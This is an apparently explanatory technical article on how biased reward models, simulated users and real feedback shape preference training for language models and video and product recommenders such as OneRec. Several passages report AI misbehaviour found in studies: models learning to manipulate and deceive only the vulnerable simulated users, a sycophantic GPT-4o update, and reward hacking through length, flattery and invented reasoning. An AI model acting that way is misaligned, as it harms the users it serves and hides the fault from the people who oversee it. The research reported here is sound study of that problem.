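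A high gold rating did not guarantee good writing. In one setting, 94 per cent of the stories from the best policy trained with a direct judge opened with the same line. A judge that compares two stories for one prompt cannot detect this repetition because it does not see the policy's stories for other prompts. OneRec's reward model has a similar limitation because it scores one session at a time.

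Raychev and colleagues also asked a different model, with 235 billion parameters, to compare the best stories from models trained by the two kinds of judge. It preferred the stories from models trained by direct judges in 42 of 80 cases, which is close to chance. The direct judges' advantage may therefore have come partly from their similarity to the gold model, which also answered directly.

### From a judge's bias to longer answers

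Length bias is easy to trace because anyone can count words. Suppose a policy's answers average 200 words, with a standard deviation of 60, and length is unrelated to quality. Quality has a standard deviation of 1 point, and the judge measures it correctly but adds 0.405 points for every 60 words. With this mild bias, an answer 60 words longer than an equally good one has a 60 per cent chance of winning under the Bradley-Terry formula.

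The table shows what happens when the judge scores several independent answers and the developer pairs the best with the worst.

| Answers per prompt | Average extra length of the preferred answer | Pairs in which the longer answer wins (%) |
|---|---|---|
| 2 | 25 words | 62 |
| 8 | 64 words | 79 |
| 128 | 117 words | 93 |

With 128 answers, a policy could fit most of the labels by learning to write more.

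To estimate the effect on the policy, suppose instead that the labels follow the Bradley-Terry probabilities and that training reaches the ideal optimum described earlier. The average length then rises by $60\times0.405/\beta$ words, which is 49 words with $\beta=0.5$ and 243 with $\beta=0.1$. The larger increase would more than double the original length and move the average up by four standard deviations. The reference model almost never produces responses that long, so real training would probably stop well short of this increase.

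Real policies do drift toward longer answers. Gao and colleagues mention seeing optimised models write very long answers when short ones would have been better. Rafailov and colleagues cite a study by Park and colleagues in which DPO kept making answers longer after the win rate had stopped improving.

Rafailov and colleagues also measured how well length alone explained the change in an answer's probability during DPO. It explained more in small models than in large ones, and more when the policy was kept close to the reference model. They hypothesize that a model with limited capacity learns the simplest feature first. If so, a high $\beta$ may reduce how far the policy drifts from the reference model while increasing the share of that drift due to length.

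The researchers also tested a length penalty. The penalised policy did better once they adjusted for length, but it still over-optimised, and it did worse than the ordinary policy when both stayed close to the reference model. The survey *Reward Hacking in the Era of Large Models* (2026) describes wordiness, flattery and invented reasoning as complementary ways for a policy to raise its score, so blocking one may leave the others.

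### Judges related to the models they judge

A judge can also favour answers because of where they came from. Developers often use a strong language model to write training answers for a smaller one, called the student. The student picks up some of the stronger model's habits, and the stronger model may reward those habits if it later acts as judge. *Preference Leakage* (2025) names this problem and reports a clear bias in each judge towards its own student. The bias was stronger for smaller students and harder to detect on subjective questions.

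Exchanging judges can expose this fault. Suppose judge A prefers its own student's answers to those of judge B's student 60 per cent of the time, while judge B prefers A's student only 45 per cent of the time. Both judges compare the same answers, so answer quality cannot explain the 15-point difference. The comparison does not show how much each judge contributes to that difference, and it could miss a preference shared by two judges from the same family.

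In preference training on synthetic pairs, this bias can lead the judge to favour familiar habits when it labels the pairs, and can then lead a related judge to reward the policy for those habits in the final test. In the story-writing experiment, the gold model, the smaller judges, the policies and the model used for the later check all came from the Qwen3 family. That does not prove that leakage affected the results, but a check by readers or an unrelated model would be stronger evidence.

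### Simulated users who say yes too often

Some developers have a language model play the user rather than judge answers. They describe a person's tastes in the prompt, and the model responds to recommendations as that person might. These simulated users tend to be too agreeable. Nair, Wu and Wang (2026), in *Prompt Optimization for User Simulation in Conversational Recommender Systems*, cite earlier findings that simulated users accept most film recommendations, while real users reject nearly half.

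If a simulator inflates acceptance rates equally for every candidate, the main effect is lost information. Suppose a real user would accept film A 60 per cent of the time and film B 40 per cent. If the user judges each film once, independently, the two answers differ, and so produce a preference pair, 52 per cent of the time. A simulator that accepts the films 95 and 90 per cent of the time produces a pair in only 14 per cent of cases, though A wins about the same share of the pairs. The pairs become biased when the simulator inflates acceptance more for some films than for others. Nair and colleagues describe this problem in simulators that favour well-known titles.

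In one study, one language model rewrote another's prompt until its responses looked more like those of Amazon reviewers. The entropy of review sentiment was 1.28 for human reviewers and 0 for GPT-3.5 and GPT-4, meaning that each model's simulated reviews all had the same sentiment. Llama 3.3 scored 1.27 with the improved prompt, but it had already scored 1.36 without it, so most of the difference between Llama and the GPT models came from the choice of model rather than the prompt.

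The results for matching individual preferences are weaker evidence than they look. Llama's yes-or-no answers correlated with people's ratings at 0.731 before the prompt was tuned and 0.726 afterwards. But the example prompts include the person's rating of the film and then ask whether the person liked it. A model can answer well by comparing that rating with a threshold, with no other information about the person's taste.

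*Mirroring Users* (Wei, Guo and colleagues, 2025) instead fits simulators to real user behaviour. Its method, UserMirrorer, gives a language model a user's history and a list of items, then has it explain ten times what the user would choose and why. Explanations that predict the user's real choice become preferred examples, and the rest become rejected examples. The method then trains a 3-billion-parameter model on these examples, first by imitation and then by DPO.

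The test was to identify which of five items a user had actually chosen, so random guessing would be right 20 per cent of the time.

| Data | Before training (%) | After training (%) |
|---|---|---|
| News articles, lists that users really saw | 19.9 | 34.0 |
| Seven other datasets, constructed lists | 22.7 | 55.0 |
| of which short videos from Kuaishou | 22.5 | 48.7 |

The news result is more relevant to a recommender. In the other datasets, the researchers built each list by adding random items and items resembling the user's history to the chosen item, so the alternatives may have been easier to rule out. On the news lists, the trained simulator was wrong about two thirds of the time. It still did slightly better than GPT-5, at 33.2 per cent.

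The way Wei and colleagues cleaned the training data may introduce its own bias. When none of the ten explanations led to the user's real choice, they discarded the case as noise. Some of those choices were surely accidental clicks, but others would have reflected real tastes that the language model failed to predict. The simulator therefore learns mostly from predictable users. It must also choose one item from every list of five, so it cannot represent someone who dislikes them all and leaves.

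### When the feedback rewards manipulation

A more accurate simulated user can still be a bad target for training. In *On Targeted Manipulation and Deception when Optimizing LLMs for User Feedback*, Williams and Carroll (2024) used reinforcement learning to train language models on simulated approval, such as a thumbs-up. Some of the simulated users responded well to manipulation, and the models reliably learned to manipulate and deceive them. Even when only 2 per cent of users were vulnerable, the models learned to identify those users and behaved properly with everyone else.

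An example shows why the other 98 per cent of users offer little protection. Suppose manipulation raises approval from 60 to 95 per cent among vulnerable users and lowers it from 60 to 30 per cent among the rest. Manipulating everyone would reduce average approval by 28.7 percentage points, so training would discourage it. Manipulating only the vulnerable users would raise the average by 0.7 points, so training would reward it, and a developer looking at the average would probably see a minor improvement.

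The experiment shows what a policy can learn when manipulation is rewarded, but not how often real people would reward it, because the researchers built the vulnerability into their simulated users. Carroll's earlier recommender experiments, described in the section on repeated rounds, had the same limitation.

Training on real users' approval can go wrong too. In April 2025 OpenAI released an update to GPT-4o, then the default model in ChatGPT, and withdrew it within days because it flattered users and encouraged bad ideas. In *Expanding on What We Missed with Sycophancy* (2025), OpenAI blamed a combination of changes, including a new reward based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings. OpenAI believed these changes had together weakened the main reward signal, which had been limiting flattery.

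This was largely label bias. The ratings came from users, some of whom give a thumbs-up to answers that agree with them, so predicting the ratings more accurately would have reproduced the problem. Live testing did not catch it either. OpenAI said the small group of users who tried the update before release seemed to like it, although some expert testers had felt something was slightly off.

### What an ensemble can and cannot correct

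The most common way to fix an unreliable reward model is to train several and combine their scores. Aouad and colleagues list ensembles and deliberately pessimistic scoring among the methods that can reduce over-optimisation. An ensemble helps less when its members make the same mistakes.

Split each member's error into a part that all the members share, with standard deviation $s$, and a private part, with standard deviation $t$. If the private parts are independent, averaging $k$ members leaves an error variance of

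$$s^2+\frac{t^2}{k}.$$

In the earlier case, quality and error both have a standard deviation of 0.5, so error accounts for half the gap between the best and worst candidates. If the error is entirely private, five members reduce that share to 17 per cent. With the same total error but $s=0.4$ and $t=0.3$, five members reduce it only to 42 per cent, and even a thousand would leave it at 39 per cent.

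Pessimistic scoring subtracts a penalty when the members disagree, or uses the lowest score. Both versions treat disagreement as a sign of error, so they miss errors on which the members agree. They can also make such errors worse, as in this example, where all five members overrate a padded answer and a concise one is better.

| | Padded answer | Concise answer |
|---|---|---|
| True quality | 1.0 | 1.6 |
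| Scores from five reward models | 2.0, 2.1, 1.9, 2.0, 2.0 | 1.6, 1.9, 1.2, 1.8, 1.5 |
| Average score | 2.00 | 1.60 |
| Average minus one standard deviation | 1.94 | 1.36 |
| Lowest score | 1.9 | 1.2 |

The concise answer loses by 0.4 points on the average score, by 0.58 with the uncertainty penalty and by 0.7 on the lowest score.

Eisenstein, Nagpal and colleagues found in *Helping or Herding?* (2023) that ensembles reduced reward hacking but did not eliminate it, because all the members could make similar errors. Ensembles whose members were pretrained separately generalised better than those whose members differed only in fine-tuning. This fits the calculation, since separate pretraining gives the members more chance to err independently. It does not help with a bias in the preference data that every member learns from.

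### Adding a few human labels

Correcting a shared error requires evidence from outside the ensemble, and for text a developer can buy it. As Xia and colleagues argued, mixing a few human labels into a large synthetic set is not enough, because the machine labels outnumber them. The developer can instead use the human labels to measure the judge's error and subtract it. For any quantity of interest, such as the training loss or the share of comparisons that longer answers win, the corrected estimate is

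$$\underbrace{\text{machine average}}_{\text{all pairs}}+\underbrace{\big(\text{human average}-\text{machine average}\big)}_{\text{pairs with both kinds of label}}.$$

Suppose a judge picks the longer answer in 70 per cent of 10,000 pairs. People label a random 500 of those pairs and pick the longer answer in 55 per cent, while the judge again picks it in 70 per cent. Subtracting this 15-point difference from the judge's figure for the whole set gives an estimate that people would pick the longer answer in 55 per cent of the 10,000 pairs.

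How much the machine labels help depends on how the judge disagrees with the human labellers. If the judge wrongly picks the longer answer in 15 per cent of pairs and never wrongly picks the shorter one, the corrected estimate has a standard error of about 1.7 percentage points, compared with 2.2 for the 500 human labels alone. If it wrongly picks the longer answer in 20 per cent of pairs and the shorter one in 5 per cent, the standard error is about 2.2, so the 10,000 machine labels add almost nothing. A consistent bias is therefore easier to correct than a mixed one once some human labels exist, even though adding synthetic pairs never averages it out.

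*DeDPO* (2026) develops a debiased form of DPO for image generators, where human preference labels are scarce. It considers synthetic labels from two sources, a separate vision-language model and the policy itself. Using the policy's own labels avoids the need for a second model, but those labels are likely to repeat the policy's mistakes, so the correction would depend heavily on the human labels.

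This method treats the human labels as correct, and it needs enough of them for each kind of error. If a judge is badly wrong on 2 per cent of pairs, a random sample of 500 will contain about ten of them, too few to measure the error precisely. A developer who suspects where the judge fails can ask people to label more of those pairs, then give each one less weight to correct for the oversampling.

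## Replacing simulated responses with real ones

Correcting a reward model requires labels from outside it. Kuaishou cannot buy such labels from annotators, but it can collect responses from its own users. When the company first built OneRec, the system received only a tiny fraction of the traffic in experiments, so nearly all the logged responses were to videos that the old system had picked.

By the time the team tested OneRec-V2, OneRec was serving 25 per cent of all traffic, and the logs held enough real responses to its recommendations to train on. Using real responses also saved computing. According to the *OneRec-V2 Technical Report*, generating and scoring extra candidates for the reward model was so computationally demanding that the team did it for only 1 per cent of users. Training on a displayed video requires neither step, because the user's response is already logged.

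### How OneRec-V2 learns from a displayed video

OneRec-V2 uses the playing-time rule from the section on watch time. The top quarter of plays count as positive, explicit dislikes count as negative, and training ignores the rest. The rule labels each video separately, so the method needs no preference pairs.

The loss, called gradient-bounded policy optimisation (GBPO), greatly reduces the effect of negative labels. Suppose a video came from the old system, and let $p$ be the policy's current probability of one of the video's codes. A positive label pushes the code's raw output up with a force of $1-p$, as in next-token training. A negative label pushes it down with the same force under a conventional reinforcement learning loss, but with a force of only $p$ under GBPO when $p$ is below one half. For a code with a probability of 1 per cent, the downward push is therefore 0.01 instead of 0.99.

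The team wanted GBPO to keep training from collapsing when it pushes down codes that the policy already avoids, and GBPO should reduce the squeezing effect for the same reason. *Exploration of Reinforcement Learning in Generative Recommendation Models* (Zheng, Li and colleagues, 2026), a follow-up on public datasets, found GBPO competitive in accuracy and more stable than the other losses it tried. Its rewards came from a frozen model, so it tested the loss but not the live feedback.

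### The old system's choices or the policy's own

The team's first live comparison had two arms with the same labelling rule and about the same number of training samples. One arm learned only from responses to the old system's recommendations. The other also learned from responses to OneRec's recommendations, including those the arm itself made. The table shows the percentage change from the first version of OneRec.

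| | Kuaishou: old system's only | Kuaishou: with OneRec's own | Lite: old system's only | Lite: with OneRec's own |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Time in the app | +0.165 | +0.227 | +0.159 | +0.353 |
| Watch time | +1.054 | +0.648 | +0.396 | +0.104 |
| Videos viewed | −0.901 | +0.716 | −2.231 | +0.575 |
| Likes | −0.186 | +2.897 | −0.534 | +4.956 |
| Follows | +2.274 | +3.661 | +1.809 | +4.800 |
| Comments | −4.982 | +6.392 | −4.860 | +5.067 |
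| Saves | −0.817 | +1.232 | −0.377 | +2.701 |
| Shares | −2.162 | +3.426 | +0.775 | +5.783 |

Adding the policy's own recommendations made every metric that had fallen rise instead. Watch time was the only metric that rose less than before, while time in the app rose more. The team concludes that the policy can improve itself by learning from responses to its recommendations.

A simple example shows how that could work. Suppose three quarters of the displayed videos are documentaries, the rest are recipe clips, and a clip is twice as likely to earn a positive label. Documentaries then receive 60 per cent of the positive labels, and a policy that learns to reproduce the positive examples will recommend 60 per cent documentaries. If the old system goes on supplying the examples, the share stays there. If the policy supplies them, documentaries fall to 43 per cent in the next round and 27 per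 cent in the one after. (This leaves out the next-token loss, which would slow the change.)

The same arithmetic applies to videos that people watch to the end and regret. If the stain-removal clip keeps getting positive labels because viewers wait for the trick, its share grows every round. Real feedback corrects the policy's mistakes about what people will watch, but it also amplifies the errors that come from using watch time as the label.

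Some of the 11-point difference in comments on the main app may also have come from the first version of OneRec, whose reward model counted likes, follows and comments. That version presumably generated most of the existing traffic, and so filled the logs with videos likely to attract those responses. A new policy that imitates the best-watched of those videos could inherit the preference without ever being rewarded for a comment.

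The reward in the arm without OneRec's recommendations uses no predicted responses, so simulator bias in the labels cannot explain that arm's results. A reward based on playing time had replaced one that combined many responses, and watch time on the main app rose by 1.054 per cent while videos viewed, comments and shares fell.

### Real feedback against a reward model

The second comparison had three arms, all using OneRec-V2's new architecture. The first scored freshly generated candidates with a reward model, the second used real feedback, including feedback on OneRec's own recommendations, and the third was a hybrid of the two. The changes are again percentages relative to the first version of OneRec.

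| | Kuaishou: reward model | Kuaishou: feedback | Kuaishou: hybrid | Lite: reward model | Lite: feedback | Lite: hybrid |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Time in the app | +0.269 | +0.299 | +0.283 | +0.163 | +0.213 | +0.207 |
| Watch time | +0.537 | +0.610 | +0.118 | +0.503 | +0.172 | −0.398 |
| Videos viewed | +0.505 | +0.647 | +0.647 | +0.457 | +0.056 | +0.083 |
| Likes | +6.552 | +2.435 | +7.010 | +7.798 | +4.008 | +6.267 |
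| Follows | +7.265 | +2.007 | +8.458 | +12.242 | +4.421 | +11.705 |
| Comments | +15.472 | +0.944 | +8.763 | +11.284 | +3.958 | +7.002 |
| Saves | +1.856 | +1.401 | +9.739 | +4.468 | +1.731 | +3.495 |
| Shares | +12.024 | +0.803 | +5.270 | +15.919 | +7.704 | +6.670 |

Real feedback did slightly better than the reward model on time in the app, which the team considers the most important measure. The reward model did far better on likes, follows, comments and shares. The team thinks this is because the reward model's score combined many kinds of response, while the feedback reward depended mainly on playing time.

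The report gives no margins of error, but it describes the feedback arm here as the same setting as the better arm of the first comparison, which makes the two tests an accidental repeat. Comments on the main app rose by 6.392 per cent in one test and 0.944 per cent in the other. For time in the app, the two tests differ by 0.07 percentage points on the main app and 0.14 on Lite. The reward-model and feedback arms differ by only 0.03 and 0.05, so real feedback's lead on this measure is too small to trust. The reward model's lead on comments, 14.5 points on the main app and 7.3 on Lite, is larger than the differences between the repeated tests and is probably real.

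The team presents the hybrid as a better balance, with gains a little below those of each method alone, but some of the figures don't fit that description. On the main app, likes, follows and saves rose more with the hybrid than with either method alone. Saves rose by 9.739 per cent, compared with less than 2 per cent for each method. Watch time rose less than with either method, and on Lite it fell. Given how much the repeats vary, the odd jump in saves may well be noise.

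None of this measures simulator bias, because the arms differ in several ways at once:

- The reward model predicted responses, and the feedback arm used recorded ones.
- The reward model counted many kinds of response, and the feedback arm counted playing time and dislikes.
- The reward model scored new candidates for a small sample of users, and the feedback arm learned from videos that the old system and OneRec had displayed.

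A closer comparison would have been a reward model that predicted only the playing-time label for the same displayed videos. The test also had no arm that used the new architecture without reinforcement learning, so it cannot show how much either reward added. The team attributes the reward-model arm's gains over the first OneRec to the architecture.

A logged response replaces the prediction $\hat r$ from the first section with one noisy observation of the real response. On average, this removes the simulator bias, $\hat r-a$, from the label of a displayed video, but the label bias, $a-v$, remains. The policy must still guess about videos the user has not seen, so some of the extrapolation problem moves from the reward model to the policy. However, a bad guess now leads to a display and a real response, which can correct it.

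Other recommenders have shown the same label bias even when trained on real feedback. *HGenPush* (2026) describes a system that chooses videos for push notifications, and reports that training on clicks alone led to clickbait. The system's developers now use fixed rules to reward what users do after they click. This catches misleading thumbnails when users leave the video immediately, but a video that people keep watching and are annoyed by afterward may still score well.

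### Pairing a real choice with a generated one

Developers without Kuaishou's traffic can replace part of the simulation. *SPRec* (Gao, Chen and colleagues, 2025) keeps preference pairs but removes the scorer. The preferred item is one the user chose, taken from the logs, and the rejected item is one the policy recommends for that user. Each round starts with supervised training on the real choices, then runs DPO on the pairs, and then generates new rejected items from the updated policy.

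Their reason for generating the rejected items comes from a result about DPO. Let $p(y\mid x)$ be how often item $y$ appears as a real choice in context $x$, and $q(y\mid x)$ how often it appears as the rejected item. The ideal policy is then

$$\pi^*(y\mid x)\;\propto\;\pi_{\text{ref}}(y\mid x)\left(\frac{p(y\mid x)}{q(y\mid x)}\right)^{1/\beta}.$$

If developers draw rejected items uniformly at random, $q$ is the same for all of them and popularity decides the outcome. With $\beta=0.1$, an item twice as common in the logs as another gains a factor of $2^{10}$, or 1,024, over it. If the policy supplies the rejected items, $q$ equals $\pi_{\text{ref}}$, and training stops changing the policy once it recommends each item as often as users chose it. Full training in each round would overshoot this point. At the same $\beta$, an item at 1.1 times its logged share would drop to about 0.4 times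 that share, so the method relies on small updates in each round.

The researchers tested SPRec on four public datasets, each with 4,096 training interactions and about 1,000 test cases. The table compares the supervised starting method, SPRec with randomly chosen rejected items, and SPRec itself. Concentration is the share of recommendations that went to the three most recommended items, and a hit means the user's real choice was in the top five recommendations.

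| | Concentration (%): supervised | random | SPRec | Hits (%): supervised | random | SPRec |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| MovieLens | 25.6 | 22.2 | 15.1 | 3.5 | 2.9 | 3.9 |
| Goodreads | 31.7 | 33.8 | 21.7 | 3.1 | 4.2 | 3.3 |
| CDs and vinyl | 26.0 | 25.4 | 16.7 | 1.3 | 1.6 | 1.4 |
| Steam games | 39.1 | 25.3 | 25.6 | 7.8 | 8.6 | 9.1 |

SPRec spread its recommendations more widely than the supervised method on every dataset, and generated rejected items beat random ones on three of them. The accuracy results are weaker, since a difference of 0.4 points is about four test cases, and random rejected items gave more hits than generated ones on Goodreads. *Improving LLM-based Recommendation with Self-Hard Negatives from Intermediate Layers* (2026) independently found relatively stable gains for SPRec over supervised methods, although its own method did better.

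It is less clear than the formula suggests how often ordinary DPO makes recommenders favour popular items. When Gao and colleagues tested a policy without giving it any user history, its recommendations concentrated almost entirely on the most popular items. When the policy did receive histories, an existing DPO method with random rejected items left concentration roughly unchanged on two datasets and reduced it on the other two. *On Negative-aware Preference Optimization for Recommendation* (2025) reports that the same method reduced popularity bias compared with supervised training. The paper measured popularity against the items in each user's history.

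SPRec avoids reward-model errors because it has no reward model, but it assumes that the user's choice was better than anything else the policy could suggest. If the policy suggests a film that the user would have loved but hasn't seen, that film becomes a rejected item. *Aligning Multimodal Sequential Recommendations via Robust Direct Preference Optimization with Sparse MoE* (2026) warns that in sparse logs this often happens to the items a good model ranks highly, and that DPO then suppresses them. As the policy improves, more of its rejected items will be good ones.

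One of SPRec's own tests is consistent with that concern. Without the supervised step, concentration on MovieLens fell to 8.4 per cent, but the hit rate also fell, from 3.9 to 1.8 per cent. Training on real choices evidently has to restore much of the accuracy lost by training against the rejected items. Those choices also carry the logs' exposure bias, which SPRec does not correct.

### Clicks and orders in Kuaishou's shop search

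Among deployed systems, practice varies. *Gryphon-v2* (2026) describes a family of generative recommenders that use learned reward models, direct feedback or rules specific to the task. Kuaishou's product search moved from the first towards the second in March 2026. Chen, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *OneSearch-V2*, replaced a separately trained reward model with the sum of three parts:

- a fixed reward when the policy generates a product that the user clicked or bought
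- a score based on the product's past click rate, which the developers limit to the range from 0 to 1
- a relevance grade from 0 to 3 for how well the product matches the query.

Only the first part is this user's real response. The grade comes from an existing relevance system, so a model still scores products that the user never saw. The past click rate comes from real behaviour, but if it mostly reflects other people's clicks, it will favour generally popular products, much as a high item mean does. The developers also gave partial credit when a generated product shares its first codes with one the user chose. This makes the reward less sparse but assumes that similar products are nearly as good.

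In offline tests, the direct reward was not clearly better than the old one. The table shows how often the top ten contained the product the user ordered or clicked.

| Training | Orders (%) | Clicks (%) |
|---|---|---|
| Supervised only | 22.14 | 24.71 |
| Old reward system | 22.21 | 25.38 |
| Direct reward | 22.65 | 24.98 |
| DPO on real behaviour, then direct reward | 23.14 | 25.68 |

The old system found more of the products users clicked, while the one using the direct reward found more of those they ordered. The deployed version did best on both, but it also had an extra DPO stage trained on users' logged choices, so the gains did not all come from the direct reward.

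The live results were similar, with the same complication. Without the new reward stage, the new search system raised the click rate per item by 2.59 per cent and orders by 1.57 per cent over the old system. With it, the gains were 3.98 and 2.11 per cent. However, the gain in the share of result pages that led to a click fell from 1.42 to 1.17 per cent. Chen and colleagues report significance against the old system, but no direct test between the new system with and without the new reward stage.

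People also inspected 3,200 query-product pairs, which gives some evidence that doesn't depend on the reward. After the new stage, the gain in relevance grew from 1.01 to 1.65 per cent, and the gain in the share of good pages grew from 1.12 to 1.37. These figures come from only 200 queries, so the differences are suggestive at best.

A platform can also adjust a direct reward to serve its own goals. During a shopping festival, the developers added one point to the relevance grade of products from new merchants, and those products moved up the results. This may help the marketplace, but it makes the recorded reward a worse measure of what the shopper wanted.

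### What live feedback costs

Real responses are sparse. A reward model can score 128 candidates for one user in a moment, while a person watches a handful of videos and reacts to few of them. Suppose 2 per cent of viewers like one video and 3 per cent like another. A test at 5 per cent significance and 80 per cent power would need about 3,800 showings of each video to tell them apart, and one user supplies only one. The policy therefore has to pool evidence across people, as a reward model does.

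Sparsity also pushes developers to use common responses over more meaningful ones. For Kuaishou's live-streaming service, *Reward Guided Decoding for Generative Recommendation* (2026) used a reward model trained on clicks because follows and gifts were too rare to predict reliably. OneRec-V2 used playing time for the same reason.

Some responses arrive too late to be useful. A swipe takes a second to record, but seven-day user retention takes a week to measure. A policy that updates continuously will have changed many times by then.

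Learning from real responses also means showing some users things they don't like. A platform can find out whether pasta enthusiasts enjoy woodworking videos only by showing them some, and many won't enjoy them. The people in the weaker arm of OneRec-V2's first comparison viewed fewer videos and commented about 5 per cent less than those who kept the existing version. They may not have minded, but the same mistake in a simulator would not have affected any users.

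A platform that shows only what its policy already favours gets no feedback on the rest. When OneRec-V2 handled every request in a separate 1 per cent test group, likes rose by 15 per cent on the main app and 13 per cent on Lite, but views of new videos with little history fell by 45 and 37 per cent respectively. Live feedback did not prevent this fall, though it may not have caused it, because the test changed the model as well as the reward. OneSearch-V2 reports its largest gain in click rate, 6.16 per cent, for newly listed products. That figure covers only products that the search displayed, so it does not show whether new products got a fairer chance to appear.

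Before launch, there is no feedback on a new policy's choices. OneRec could not have become good enough to serve a quarter of Kuaishou's traffic without its reward model, or at least the old system's logs. A developer may also have to choose between versions before launch by their predicted scores, which can mislead. *Adaptive Loss Balancing for Noise-Robust GRPO in Generative Recommendation* (2026) describes a two-week live test in which a policy that had improved some offline reward measures did not significantly change the main engagement measures.
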